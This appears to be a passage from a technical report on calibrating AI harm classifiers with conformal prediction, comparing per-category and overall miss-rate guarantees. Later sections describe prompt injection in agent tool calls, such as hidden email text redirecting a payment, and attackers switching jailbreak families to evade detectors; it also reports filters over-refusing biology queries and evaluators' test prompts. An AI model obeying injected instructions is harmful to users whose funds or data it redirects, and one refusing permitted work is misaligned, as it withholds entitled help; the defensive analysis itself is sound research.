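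Each category needs at least 299 labels for 95% confidence, so the budget covers only three categories. The operator could use 897 labels on the three most dangerous ones and merge the other seven. The remaining 103 labels can guarantee a 3% limit on the merged group's miss rate at the same confidence, if the group's mix matches real traffic.

Labels beyond the minimum don't always help. Under the on-average rule with a 1% limit, k stays at 1 from 99 prompts to 198, so going from 99 to 150 tends to make the threshold stricter than necessary. The extra 51 prompts are more useful in another category, unless the operator can collect 199 and raise k to 2. At 95% confidence, k rises from 1 to 2 at 473 prompts.

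If the system applies the lowest category threshold to all traffic, that threshold determines the false-alarm rate, so labels beyond the minimum are most useful in the category that sets it. The operator should identify this category from a separate pilot sample, because collecting more prompts after the first calibration scores looked bad would be another way of choosing after seeing the scores.

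A guarantee for the average across categories is less demanding. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) lets the operator choose a weight w for each category and guarantees that the weighted average of the miss rates stays within a set limit. To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts from that limit the largest value of w/n across the categories, where n is the number of calibration examples in a category. Dividing the labels among the categories in proportion to their weights makes this correction as small as possible.

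With ten equally weighted categories of 100 prompts each, the correction is 0.1 percentage points, which reduces a 1% limit to 0.9%. If the bioweapons category has only 30 prompts, the correction is 0.33 points and the limit becomes 0.67%. A category with few prompts therefore has little effect on this guarantee, but an empty one can make the guarantee useless, because the method assumes that the system misses every prompt in it. If the empty category's weight is more than 1%, the system has to flag everything.

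An operator who wants to compare methods on categories with few examples should also plan for extra labeled examples for testing. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they couldn't demonstrate any improvement in the worst class, even for thresholds chosen using the test labels.

Finding enough prompts in real traffic can take a lot of labeling. If 2% of harmful prompts concern bioweapons, an operator who labels harmful prompts at random needs about 4,950 to find 99 about bioweapons. Searching only flagged prompts would reduce the labeling, but it would leave out the low-scoring prompts that the classifier already misses, making the calibration scores and the threshold too high.

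## Guarantees for an unknown mix of harmful requests

Pooled calibration limits the miss rate for the mix of categories in the calibration set. That mix usually reflects how a red team planned its work. For example, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models refuse 200 harmful prompts. The set has 10 prompts for each of 14 harm categories and 60 more from real chat logs, with a cap on each category so that common harms wouldn't dominate. This design is useful for comparing categories, but its proportions don't show how often real users make each kind of request.

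### How the mix changes the miss rate

The classifier in the earlier example misses 1% of fraud prompts, 3% of self-harm prompts and 50% of bioweapons prompts. When these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of harmful prompts, the overall miss rate is 2.1%. If bioweapons rise to 20% and fraud falls to 72%, it becomes

0.72 × 1% + 0.08 × 3% + 0.20 × 50% = 10.96%

The overall miss rate is now 11%, although the classifier and its threshold have not changed. Each percentage point that moves from fraud to bioweapons adds 0.49 points to the overall rate, while a point that moves from fraud to self-harm adds only 0.02. The operator therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of the bioweapons share than of the other two.

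Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. The categories' shares change, but the prompts within each category still come from the same distribution. The methods below all assume this, so changes within a category can invalidate them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the data can change arbitrarily, no method can recover every class's correct threshold without labels from deployment.

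If every harm becomes rarer by the same factor, the miss rate stays the same because it is calculated only from harmful prompts, but the share of flagged prompts that are harmful falls. Suppose 10,000 of a million prompts are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1%. About half of the flagged prompts are then harmful. If every harm becomes ten times rarer, that share falls to about 9%.

The miss rate does change if only some harms become rarer. If fraud prompts alone fall to a tenth of their former number, bioweapons prompts rise from 2% to 10.5% of harmful prompts, and the overall miss rate rises to 7%.

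### Calibrating for a known mix

If the operator knows the mix in deployment, the calibration set doesn't have to match it. The method in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* gives more weight to calibration prompts from categories that are underrepresented:

1. Give each calibration prompt the weight q/n, where q is its category's share of harmful prompts in deployment and n is the number of calibration prompts in that category.
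2. Sort the calibration prompts by score.
3. Set the threshold at the highest calibration score that has a total weight of at most α below it.

The system doesn't need to know a live prompt's category. Suppose the operator has 100 calibration prompts per category, a 2% limit and a deployment mix of 72% fraud, 8% self-harm and 20% bioweapons. The lowest scores are:

| Score | Category | Weight | Running total |
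|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 0.07 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 0.10 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 0.12 | Self-harm | 0.08% | 0.68% |
| 0.15 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 0.88% |
| 0.18 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 1.08% |
| 0.21 | Fraud | 0.72% | 1.80% |
| 0.24 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 2.00% |
| 0.27 | Bioweapons | 0.20% | 2.20% |

The threshold is 0.27, because the eight prompts below it have a total weight of exactly 2%. With the original mix of 90%, 8% and 2%, the same eight prompts would weigh only 1.1%, so the threshold could be higher.

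The average miss rate under this rule can exceed the limit by up to the largest q/n, which is 0.72 percentage points here. A new fraud prompt is exchangeable with the 100 fraud prompts in the calibration set, and swapping it with one of them moves at most 0.72% of the weight. To guarantee an average miss rate of at most 2%, the operator can subtract this amount and calibrate for 1.28%, which lowers the threshold to 0.21. With 720 fraud prompts instead of 100, the correction would be 0.20 points.

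One small category can determine how far the rule falls short of its target. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* reports a simulation with a 20% limit in which the shortfall was similar whether every group had a single calibration example or only one group did and the rest had 100. The simulation was designed to be as hard as possible, and the shortfall in a typical problem may depend more on the average group size.

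Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use a closely related weight, w = q/p, where p is the category's share in the source of the calibration data. If the three categories are equally common there, the weights are 2.16 for fraud, 0.24 for self-harm and 0.60 for bioweapons. For a new prompt in category y, the threshold is the highest calibration score T for which

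[w(y) + total weight of calibration prompts below T] / [w(y) + total weight of all calibration prompts] ≤ α

The formula counts the new prompt's weight, w(y), as if the system had missed that prompt. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule, because the k − 1 calibration prompts below the threshold plus the new prompt make k out of n + 1.

If the weights are correct, the guarantee is exact, but the threshold depends on the new prompt's category. In the example, the threshold is 0.21 for fraud and 0.24 for the other two categories. A system that can't identify the category has to use 0.21, which is also the threshold given by the correction above.

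### Estimating the mix from a random sample

In practice, the operator has to estimate the mix. The most direct way is to draw random prompts from live traffic, find the harmful ones and label their categories. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* shows that using each category's share of the m harmful prompts as its weight adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the average miss rate. This is one percentage point for 99 harmful prompts and 0.1 points for 999.

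That result averages over possible samples, and a single sample can be badly unrepresentative. If bioweapons prompts make up 2% of harmful prompts, a sample of 99 has a 14% chance of containing none. Their estimated weight is then zero, so they have no effect on the threshold.

Random sampling also requires checking many prompts when harm is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 999 harmful ones means checking about a million. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method that Pinterest uses to estimate how often users see prohibited content. The system samples high-risk items more often, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If this method were applied to prompts, a sampled prompt with a 1-in-10 chance of selection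 would count as 10 prompts, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance would count as 1,000.

This raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the estimate still accounts for violations that the risk model scores low. But relying too heavily on the risk score widens the confidence interval, because a few low-scoring items then carry very large weights. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

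Labelling errors can also distort the shares of rare categories. Suppose 0.1% of all prompts concern bioweapons, and a labeller recognizes 90% of them but also gives that label to 0.1% of other prompts. The measured share is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula,

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of true cases that the labeller recognizes and f is the share of other prompts that it labels wrongly. The formula gives 0.1% here, but only if the operator knows both error rates accurately.

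### The bias in flagged traffic

Flagged prompts, which operators often review anyway, give a skewed estimate of the mix. The classifier catches some categories more often than others, so the categories it misses most look rarer than they are.

Suppose reviewers confirm 100 flagged prompts as harmful, 90 from category A and 10 from category B. If the classifier catches 90% of A and 20% of B, the original numbers were about

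A: 90 / 0.90 = 100

B: 10 / 0.20 = 50

The true shares are therefore 67% and 33%, not 90% and 10%. The detection rates must be for the threshold the system used when it flagged the prompts. The operator can estimate these rates from labelled harmful prompts, provided those prompts resemble live ones in the same category.

The correction becomes unreliable when a detection rate is low or uncertain. If the 20% rate comes from catching 10 of 50 test prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. Category B could then have had from 30 to 100 prompts, or 23% to 50% of the total. Chance variation in the number of flagged prompts, which was ten here, would widen that range further.

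If the classifier detects 1% of the harmful prompts in a category, each one it flags represents about 100, and flagging none is still compatible with almost 300 at 95% confidence. If its detection rate is zero, flagged traffic gives no information about how many harmful prompts the category contains, so the operator has to sample unflagged prompts or assume a range.

### Estimating the mix from predicted categories

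Another method uses a model, such as the router described earlier, to predict each prompt's category. Suppose it predicts bioweapons for 80% of bioweapons prompts and 5% of other harmful prompts. If it predicts bioweapons for 12.5% of harmful prompts in deployment, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true bioweapons share of (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%.

With more categories, the operator solves a system of equations. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, write it as

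w = C⁻¹q*

C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of predicted and true category occurs in the calibration data. The vector q* contains the shares of predicted categories in deployment, and w contains the weights q/p. The equation has a unique solution only if C is invertible. If the router predicts bioweapons equally often for every category, its predictions can't be used to estimate the bioweapons share. If the 80% and 5% were 10% and 5%, an error of one percentage point in the predicted share would change the estimate by 20 points.

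The deployment sample must contain only harmful prompts, or the operator must treat harmless prompts as another category. The second approach is difficult when harm is rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and 2% of that concerns bioweapons, one prompt in 50,000 concerns bioweapons. A router that wrongly predicts bioweapons for 0.1% of harmless prompts would produce about 50 false predictions for each real bioweapons prompt.

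*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mix by averaging the router's predicted probabilities. Its guarantee requires this average to be correct for every mix that might occur. This is hard to meet because a fixed router that makes mistakes can't average correctly for all mixes. The router above would estimate a bioweapons share of 6.5% when the true share is 2%, and its estimate would be correct only when the true share is 20%.

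The method still worked well in their experiments. They divided images into 26 groups, created 100 different mixes and set a 5% limit on errors. The error rate exceeded the limit in some mixes with pooled calibration, but stayed close to 5% with the estimated weights. They also tested a related method for detecting a language model's wrong answers. They calibrated it only on wrong answers, much as one calibrates a harm classifier only on harmful prompts, and weighted each example by its similarity to the new question. The share of wrong answers it caught varied less across mixes of trivia and mathematics than it did with pooled calibration.

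### Allowing for errors in the weights

When the weights are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee holds only in the limit as the samples used for estimation grow. In their test on wine quality, the shares of three classes changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Estimated weights did much better than no correction, but slightly worse than the true weights.

Studies of molecular data also show that the benefit of weighting depends on how well the weights are estimated. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that estimated weights restored the intended error rate. But in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), every method fell somewhat short under stronger shifts, because the weights came from predicted labels.

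Si and colleagues account for this error by calculating a Clopper–Pearson interval for every entry in C and q*, then carrying the intervals through each step of solving the equations. This gives a range for each weight, and they choose a threshold that is valid for all weights in those ranges. The resulting high-confidence guarantee covers errors in both the weights and the calibration scores.

In one of their image tests, with 13 classes and a 10% limit, the share of one class rose from 7.7% to about 44%. A method that ignored errors in the weights exceeded the limit. Their method stayed within the limit, but was more cautious than necessary when the shift was small and data were limited.

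The tests used at least 26,000 labelled calibration examples, far more than most red teams have. The method also needs K(K + 1) intervals for K categories, or 156 for twelve categories. With only a few hundred prompts per category, these intervals could be so wide that the system flags nearly everything.

### The worst mix within stated ranges

An operator who can't estimate the weights precisely may still be able to limit them. Suppose bioweapons make up at most 10% of harmful prompts, self-harm makes up at most 8%, and fraud accounts for the rest. For a fixed classifier, *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes that the total cost is a linear function of the class shares. The same is true of the overall miss rate, so finding the worst mix is a linear program:

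Maximize w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃, where the weights add up to 1 and each lies within its range.

When each category has its own range, the solution is simple. The operator gives every category its minimum share, then assigns what remains to the category with the highest miss rate until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, and so on. In the example, bioweapons get 10%, self-harm gets 8% and fraud gets the remaining 82%:

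0.10 × 50% + 0.08 × 3% + 0.82 × 1% = 6.06%

| What the operator knows | Worst mix (fraud / self-harm / bioweapons) | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact mix | 90% / 8% / 2% | 2.1% |
| Self-harm at most 8%, bioweapons at most 10% | 82% / 8% / 10% | 6.1% |
| Self-harm at most 8%, bioweapons at most 20% | 72% / 8% / 20% | 11.0% |
| Nothing | 0% / 0% / 100% | 50.0% |

The ranges for the shares can come from a random sample of harmful prompts. If 5 of 100 sampled prompts concern bioweapons, the 95% upper confidence limit on their share is about 10%. The miss rates are usually estimates too, so a high-confidence bound has to use their upper confidence limits and divide the permitted chance of failure among all the estimates.

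The operator can also calculate the weighted threshold for every allowed mix and use the lowest. Lowering a threshold never increases the miss rate, so the guarantee holds for each of those mixes.

### When nothing is known about the mix

Without any limits on the weights, the worst mix consists entirely of the category with the highest miss rate. In the example, that category is bioweapons, with a miss rate of 50%. To guarantee an overall miss rate of at most 2% for every possible mix, the operator has to meet a 2% limit in every category. Meeting that limit in every category is also sufficient, for the same reason that Yang and Jin's max-p guarantee covers any mix.

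Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that calibrating each class separately removes the need to estimate the weights, but can make predictions less precise. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, calibrating for the hardest group kept errors within the limit in every mix, but the error rate was far below 5%. A harm classifier calibrated this way would raise unnecessary false alarms.

An on-average guarantee in every category protects against any mix that doesn't depend on the thresholds. However, attackers may discover which category has an unusually lenient threshold and concentrate on it. Suppose ten categories have separate thresholds, each set from 199 independent prompts with a 2% limit. About half the time, at least one category's true miss rate is above 3.6%, and if attackers send only prompts from that category, their prompts are missed at that rate. The joint high-confidence guarantee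 described earlier prevents this, except with its stated probability of failure.

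## Choosing between a worst-category guarantee and an overall one

An operator who wants a 5% limit on misses must decide what the limit applies to. An overall guarantee limits the average miss rate for an assumed mix of harms, while a worst-category guarantee limits the miss rate in every category. The worst-category guarantee is stronger, but it can cause many more false alarms.

### The two problems

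Let F(t) be the false-alarm rate at threshold t, and let each category have weight w and miss rate m(t). The operator wants as few false alarms as the limit allows:

- Overall guarantee: minimize F(t) subject to w₁m₁(t) + w₂m₂(t) + … ≤ α
- Worst-category guarantee: minimize F(t) subject to max(m₁(t), m₂(t), …) ≤ α

Jawad and colleagues judge guardrails by the same two quantities: the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless prompts let through (1 − F).

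The solution to each problem is the highest threshold that meets the limit. For the worst-category guarantee, this is the lowest of the category thresholds.

A worst-category guarantee is an overall guarantee for the least favourable mix of categories, in which the hardest category has all the weight. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same idea in training, using group distributionally robust optimization.

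### An example with normal distributions

Suppose one classifier scores all prompts, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for harmless prompts, 4 for fraud, 3 for self-harm and 2 for bioweapons. Fraud makes up 90% of harmful prompts, self-harm 8% and bioweapons 2%. The operator knows these distributions exactly, so there is no sampling error.

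If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

F(t) = 1 − Φ(t) and m(t) = Φ(t − centre)

Bioweapons prompts have the lowest scores, so they determine the worst-category threshold. Setting Φ(t − 2) = 5% gives t − 2 = −1.645, or t = 0.355. The overall threshold solves

0.90 Φ(t − 4) + 0.08 Φ(t − 3) + 0.02 Φ(t − 2) = 5%

which gives t = 2.084.

| | Overall guarantee | Worst-category guarantee |
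|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.084 | 0.355 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.9% | 36.1% |
| Fraud missed | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Self-harm missed | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| Bioweapons missed | 53.3% | 5.0% |
| All harmful prompts missed | 5.0% | 0.14% |

Out of a million harmless prompts, the system flags about 19,000 under the overall guarantee and about 361,000 under the worst-category guarantee. Because all categories share one threshold, the worst-category guarantee also makes the system far stricter on fraud and self-harm than the operator asked. For this mix, a 5% worst-category limit gives the same threshold as a 0.14% overall limit.

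Only the bioweapons limit affects the worst-category threshold. Yang and Jin prove a similar result for the smallest prediction sets that meet a limit for every source. Their optimization gives each source a weight, and any source with a positive weight is exactly at its limit. These weights show which sources make the sets larger.

The choice of guarantee also affects which improvements seem worthwhile. If retraining moved the centre for bioweapons from 2 to 3, false alarms would fall from 36.1% to 8.8% under the worst-category guarantee, but only from 1.9% to 1.5% under the overall one. An operator who tracks only the overall rate therefore has little reason to retrain for bioweapons.

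Real filters show similar differences. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), raising a filter's threshold barely changed how often the system answered harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, because nearly all of them scored very high. But the system answered many more of the unsafe requests in XSTest. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two kinds of violation, at false-alarm rates of 9% and 10%. Llama Guard missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the instructions that attackers had hidden in an AI agent's data.

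### The case for a worst-category guarantee

Attackers can choose the category with the highest miss rate. In the example, if everyone who sends harmful prompts switched to bioweapons, the miss rate under the overall guarantee would rise from 5% to 53%. One reply is that many people who send harmful prompts don't choose a category strategically. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm doesn't pick that topic because its threshold is lenient.

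Rare harms may also be the gravest. At release, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. However, a rare harm can be minor, and a worst-category guarantee with one limit treats a missed request for a fake concert ticket like a missed request for a pathogen. This is a reason to set different limits for different harms, but it doesn't justify letting low miss rates on common harms offset high miss rates on grave ones.

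The third argument is that the operator rarely knows the weights. A random sample of traffic can narrow them down, but only for past traffic, and a newly published jailbreak can change the mix within a day.

Getting the overall rate right does little to ensure the right rate for a small group. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) compared overall calibration with separate calibration for each class in 315 combinations of data set and model, with a target of 90%. With overall calibration, the predictions included the true class for only 30.5% of minority cases on average, compared with 92.2% with separate calibration.

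### The case for an overall guarantee

One hard category can make the whole system unusable. Few people would keep using a chatbot that refused 36% of their harmless prompts, and those who left would lose its benefits without becoming any safer. Strict filters can also obstruct safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

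This disadvantage affects everyone if the system can't tell the categories apart. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) describes the same problem in predictions for Alzheimer's patients. Making a single prediction band wide enough for people with a high-risk gene variant would have made it 1.2 times as wide for all patients. Separate calibration left the band for people without the variant at its original width.

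Supporters of a worst-category guarantee can reply that a 36% false-alarm rate is a sign of a weakness in the classifier that the operator should fix. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. By September 2026, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. Fable 5 passes a blocked biology query to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. For self-harm, a system can offer support instead of refusing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the model to calm such conversations and direct people to professional care.

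The other main argument for an overall guarantee is that total harm depends on volume. Out of 10,000 harmful prompts in the example, reducing the fraud miss rate by one percentage point catches 90 more prompts, while the same reduction for bioweapons catches two more. A common category can involve very large numbers of people. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Not all of them ask for anything harmful, but a detector that missed 1% of these users would overlook about 12,000 people a week.

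Counting misses measures harm only if every miss does equal damage. In the example, the choice is between catching 90 more fraud prompts and catching two more bioweapons prompts. Catching the bioweapons prompts prevents more harm if missing one does more than 45 times as much damage as missing a fraud prompt. Many people would put the ratio far higher, but nobody can measure it well.

### Limits set by severity

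An operator can keep a limit for every category but make it stricter for graver harms, as aircraft certification does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives guidelines for how often an airliner's systems may fail, based on how serious the effects are. The allowed probability per flight hour is about one in 1,000 for minor failures, one in 100,000 for major ones, one in 10 million for hazardous ones and one in a billion for catastrophic ones.

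These figures limit how often a failure happens, whereas a miss rate is a share of the harmful prompts received. To convert one into the other, the operator divides the number of misses it would tolerate by the expected number of harmful prompts. For 10,000 harmful prompts a month, this might give:

| Category | Harmful prompts | Tolerable misses | Limit on miss rate | Minimum calibration prompts, on average |
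|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9,000 | 450 | 5% | 19 |
| Self-harm | 800 | 16 | 2% | 49 |
| Bioweapons | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 199 |

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail, but the number of bioweapons prompts depends on people's intentions. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. If the number of bioweapons prompts rises tenfold, a 0.5% miss rate lets through ten a month instead of one.

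Setting miss-rate limits by severity reduces false alarms only if the category that is hardest to detect is one of the less serious ones. In the normal-distribution example, the hardest category is bioweapons, and its 0.5% limit requires a threshold of −0.58, which flags 72% of harmless prompts. If the hardest category were a mild harm with a 20% limit, and the other limits stayed at 5%, the threshold would be 1.16 and the false-alarm rate 12%.

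Strict limits also disrupt less in categories with little legitimate use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that these categories may be easier to defend without losing beneficial uses. Severity can also vary within a topic. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four levels. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. It also aims to block high-risk work, such as developing exploits, until it can better identify legitimate users. It allows many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. It doesn't intend to block the fourth level, ordinary defensive work.

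### A weighted harm budget

Instead of setting several limits, the operator can assign a cost c to each missed prompt and limit the total. The constraint becomes

(w₁c₁m₁ + w₂c₂m₂ + …) / (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) ≤ α

This is an overall guarantee with weights that reflect both volume and severity. With costs of 1 for fraud, 5 for self-harm and 100 for bioweapons, bioweapons get 61% of the weight instead of 2%. In the example, a 5% limit then gives a threshold of 0.60, which produces 27.4% false alarms and misses 8.1% of bioweapons prompts. Lowering the bioweapons cost to 10 raises the threshold to 1.35, which reduces false alarms to 8.9% but increases bioweapons misses to 25.8%. The result depends heavily on the bioweapons cost, which the operator has to choose by judgment.

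*CHOIR* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit the average loss when predicting how badly people are hurt in car crashes. If the predicted set of injury levels leaves out the true level, the loss is the cost of an injury at the true level, taken from a US government scale.

The method requires more calibration data when one type of miss is weighted much more heavily than the rest, because it allows for the new case being a miss with the largest weight. With weights of 1, 5 and 100, a system that misses every harmful prompt has an average weighted loss of 3.3 per prompt, and 5% of that is 0.165. The operator then needs 0.165(n + 1) ≥ 100, or at least 606 calibration prompts in the same mix as real traffic, only about 12 of which would concern bioweapons. An ordinary 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration prompts.

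### The worst mix within ranges

An operator who can bound the category weights without knowing them exactly can guarantee a limit on the overall miss rate for the worst mix within those bounds. In the next table, self-harm makes up at most 8% of harmful prompts except in the last row, and the limit on the overall miss rate is 5%.

| Bioweapons share | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Bioweapons missed |
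|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2%, with self-harm exactly 8% | 2.08 | 1.9% | 53.3% |
| At most 10% | 1.63 | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| At most 20% | 1.24 | 10.7% | 22.4% |
| Any mix | 0.355 | 36.1% | 5.0% |

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend this kind of comparison before choosing a range. They show that widening the range of possibilities produces a nearly optimal trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, and that the trade-off shows where robustness greatly reduces ordinary performance. Here, allowing for up to 20% bioweapons prompts raises the false alarm rate by about nine percentage points, and protecting against every mix raises it by another 25. Even with the 20% range, the system misses more than a fifth of bioweapons prompts, so this approach suits operators who care mainly about total misses.

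### Human review for one hard category

The operator can also take bioweapons, the hard category, out of the automatic decision. Self-harm then sets the threshold for a 5% worst-category limit at 1.355, with 8.8% false alarms. The system misses 26% of bioweapons prompts at that threshold, so human reviewers would need to find the missed prompts among those that score between 0.355 and 1.355. That range contains 27% of all harmless prompts, far too many for people to read.

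Review becomes practical if a second model can recognize the topic. Suppose it recognizes 99% of bioweapons prompts as being about biology and also selects 2% of harmless prompts. Reviewers check only the selected prompts that score below 1.355, which means at most 20,000 per million harmless prompts. If they wrongly approve 10% of the bioweapons prompts they see, the overall bioweapons miss rate is at most

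1% + 0.10 × 26% = 3.6%

This figure is a guarantee only if the operator has valid limits on the errors of both the topic model and the reviewers. It is simpler to run fresh bioweapons prompts through the whole process, including the reviewers, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson limit from the misses.

Companies can also review users instead of prompts. OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers. In a 2025 document, Anthropic describes exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their organization, policy compliance and information security. Such programmes reduce the harm from false alarms, so the operator can keep a strict threshold for everyone else, but the classifier's guarantee doesn't cover misuse by approved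 users.

### Harm types and attack families

Miss-rate limits based on severity suit harm types because attackers can't substitute most types of harm for one another. Someone who wants to make a pathogen gains nothing from a lenient threshold for fraud. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harms. That difference may be reasonable if the other harms are less serious. Harm types that serve the same purpose, such as chemical and biological weapons, should have similar limits, since an attacker might accept either.

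An attacker can switch between attack families, making the same request through role-play, in Zulu or with a suffix found by automated search, and only one version has to work. An attacker who knows that the MTK detector misses nearly all SAA prompts on Llama-3 will use SAA, so the detector's much lower average miss rate is a poor measure of its protection against that attacker. Attack families therefore need a worst-category guarantee, with the same miss-rate limit for every family that can carry the same request.

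Even a worst-category guarantee applies to single prompts, not to repeated attempts by the same attacker. If each of twelve attack families has a 5% miss rate and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries a request once in each family has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of getting through at least once. Operators can set lower miss-rate limits or act against accounts after several flagged prompts.

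An operator can combine the two approaches by using narrow categories for the gravest harms and broader ones for everything else. For example, it could calibrate bioweapons prompts separately in each of twelve attack families, which takes at least 1,188 prompts for a 1% on-average limit. An overall guarantee with measured weights is easier to defend where the harmful prompts come mainly from people who aren't trying to evade the classifier, as with much self-harm content.

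### What a certificate should state

A published certificate should let readers work out which prompts the guarantee covers and what it assumes. The next table gives an example for a worst-category guarantee.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Categories | Fraud, self-harm and bioweapons, with written definitions |
| Limits on the miss rate | 5%, 2% and 1% |
| Calibration samples | 80, 203 and 408 independent prompts, with their sources and dates |
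| Confidence | 95% that all three limits hold |
| Weights assumed | None |
| False-alarm rate | 9% of 10,000 random harmless prompts |
| System tested | Classifier version, thresholds and any human review |

These are the smallest samples that allow joint 95% confidence for the three limits, using the union bound.

Changing a category's definition can change the results without improving the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so a low miss rate for cyberattacks would not cover most scam messages.

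The certificate should also give the date the limits were set. Aldirawi and Guo note that their guarantee assumes limits fixed in advance, and that choosing them after seeing each group's sample size requires a separate argument. The sample sizes in the certificate should count independent templates, not rewritten variants.

The confidence statement should specify whether the guarantee is on-average or high-confidence, and whether it covers each category separately or all of them together. Covering all of them together can be infeasible when some categories are rare. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which calibrates checks on passport-style photographs for each type of fault, lists a useful guarantee for all types at once as an open problem.

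The certificate for an overall guarantee should also list the weights, with their source, date and margin of error. If the guarantee covers a range of mixes, the certificate should give that range, and if it uses a harm budget, the certificate should list the harm assigned to each kind of miss. Publishing each category's miss rate alongside the overall figure lets readers apply their own weights.

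A certificate can be meaningless without a false-alarm rate, since a system that flags everything meets every limit on miss rates. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024) make the same point about equalizing miss rates between demographic groups in *Fair Risk Control*, and they report accuracy as well as miss rates. In their test on images of faces, the calibrated model classified 86% of pixels correctly, compared with 84% and 92% for two baselines.

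The FAA asks applicants to justify the assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques behind any claim that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. It generally does not accept a calculation alone. For a harm classifier, the equivalent justification is an explanation of why the calibration prompts resemble those real attackers send.

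## Published tests of category-by-category calibration

The closest published test on language models concerns the actions of AI agents instead of harmful requests. These agents act by calling tools such as an email program or a bank's payment system. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each kind of value an agent passes to a tool.

### Prompt injection in tool calls

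Agents often read text that their users did not write, such as emails and web pages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) defines prompt injection as the use of instructions hidden in such text to redirect the model from its task. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice, hidden text in the email may redirect the payment to an attacker's account.

A tool call consists of an operation and several values, or fields. Rahman and colleagues assign each field a role. Target fields hold an action's destination, such as a recipient or a payment account. Other roles include credentials, commands and content, such as the body of an email. Outside text may properly influence an email's body, but it should never determine the recipient. A field counts as violated if outside text changes its value against the user's intent.

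The detector's score for a field is

(similarity to the untrusted text) − (similarity to the user's request)

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high score suggests that the value came from outside text, so the system blocks fields that score above the threshold. It then restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise stops or asks for review.

This detector is fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.71 for target fields. One likely reason is that an honest invoice's account number may also appear only in the email, which would give it a high score too. Some experiments use a stronger score, with an AUROC of 0.93, that compares each field with the attacker's goal. No real system could compute this score, because it depends on text that only the attacker has, so it mainly shows what a better detector might achieve.

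### Recorded runs

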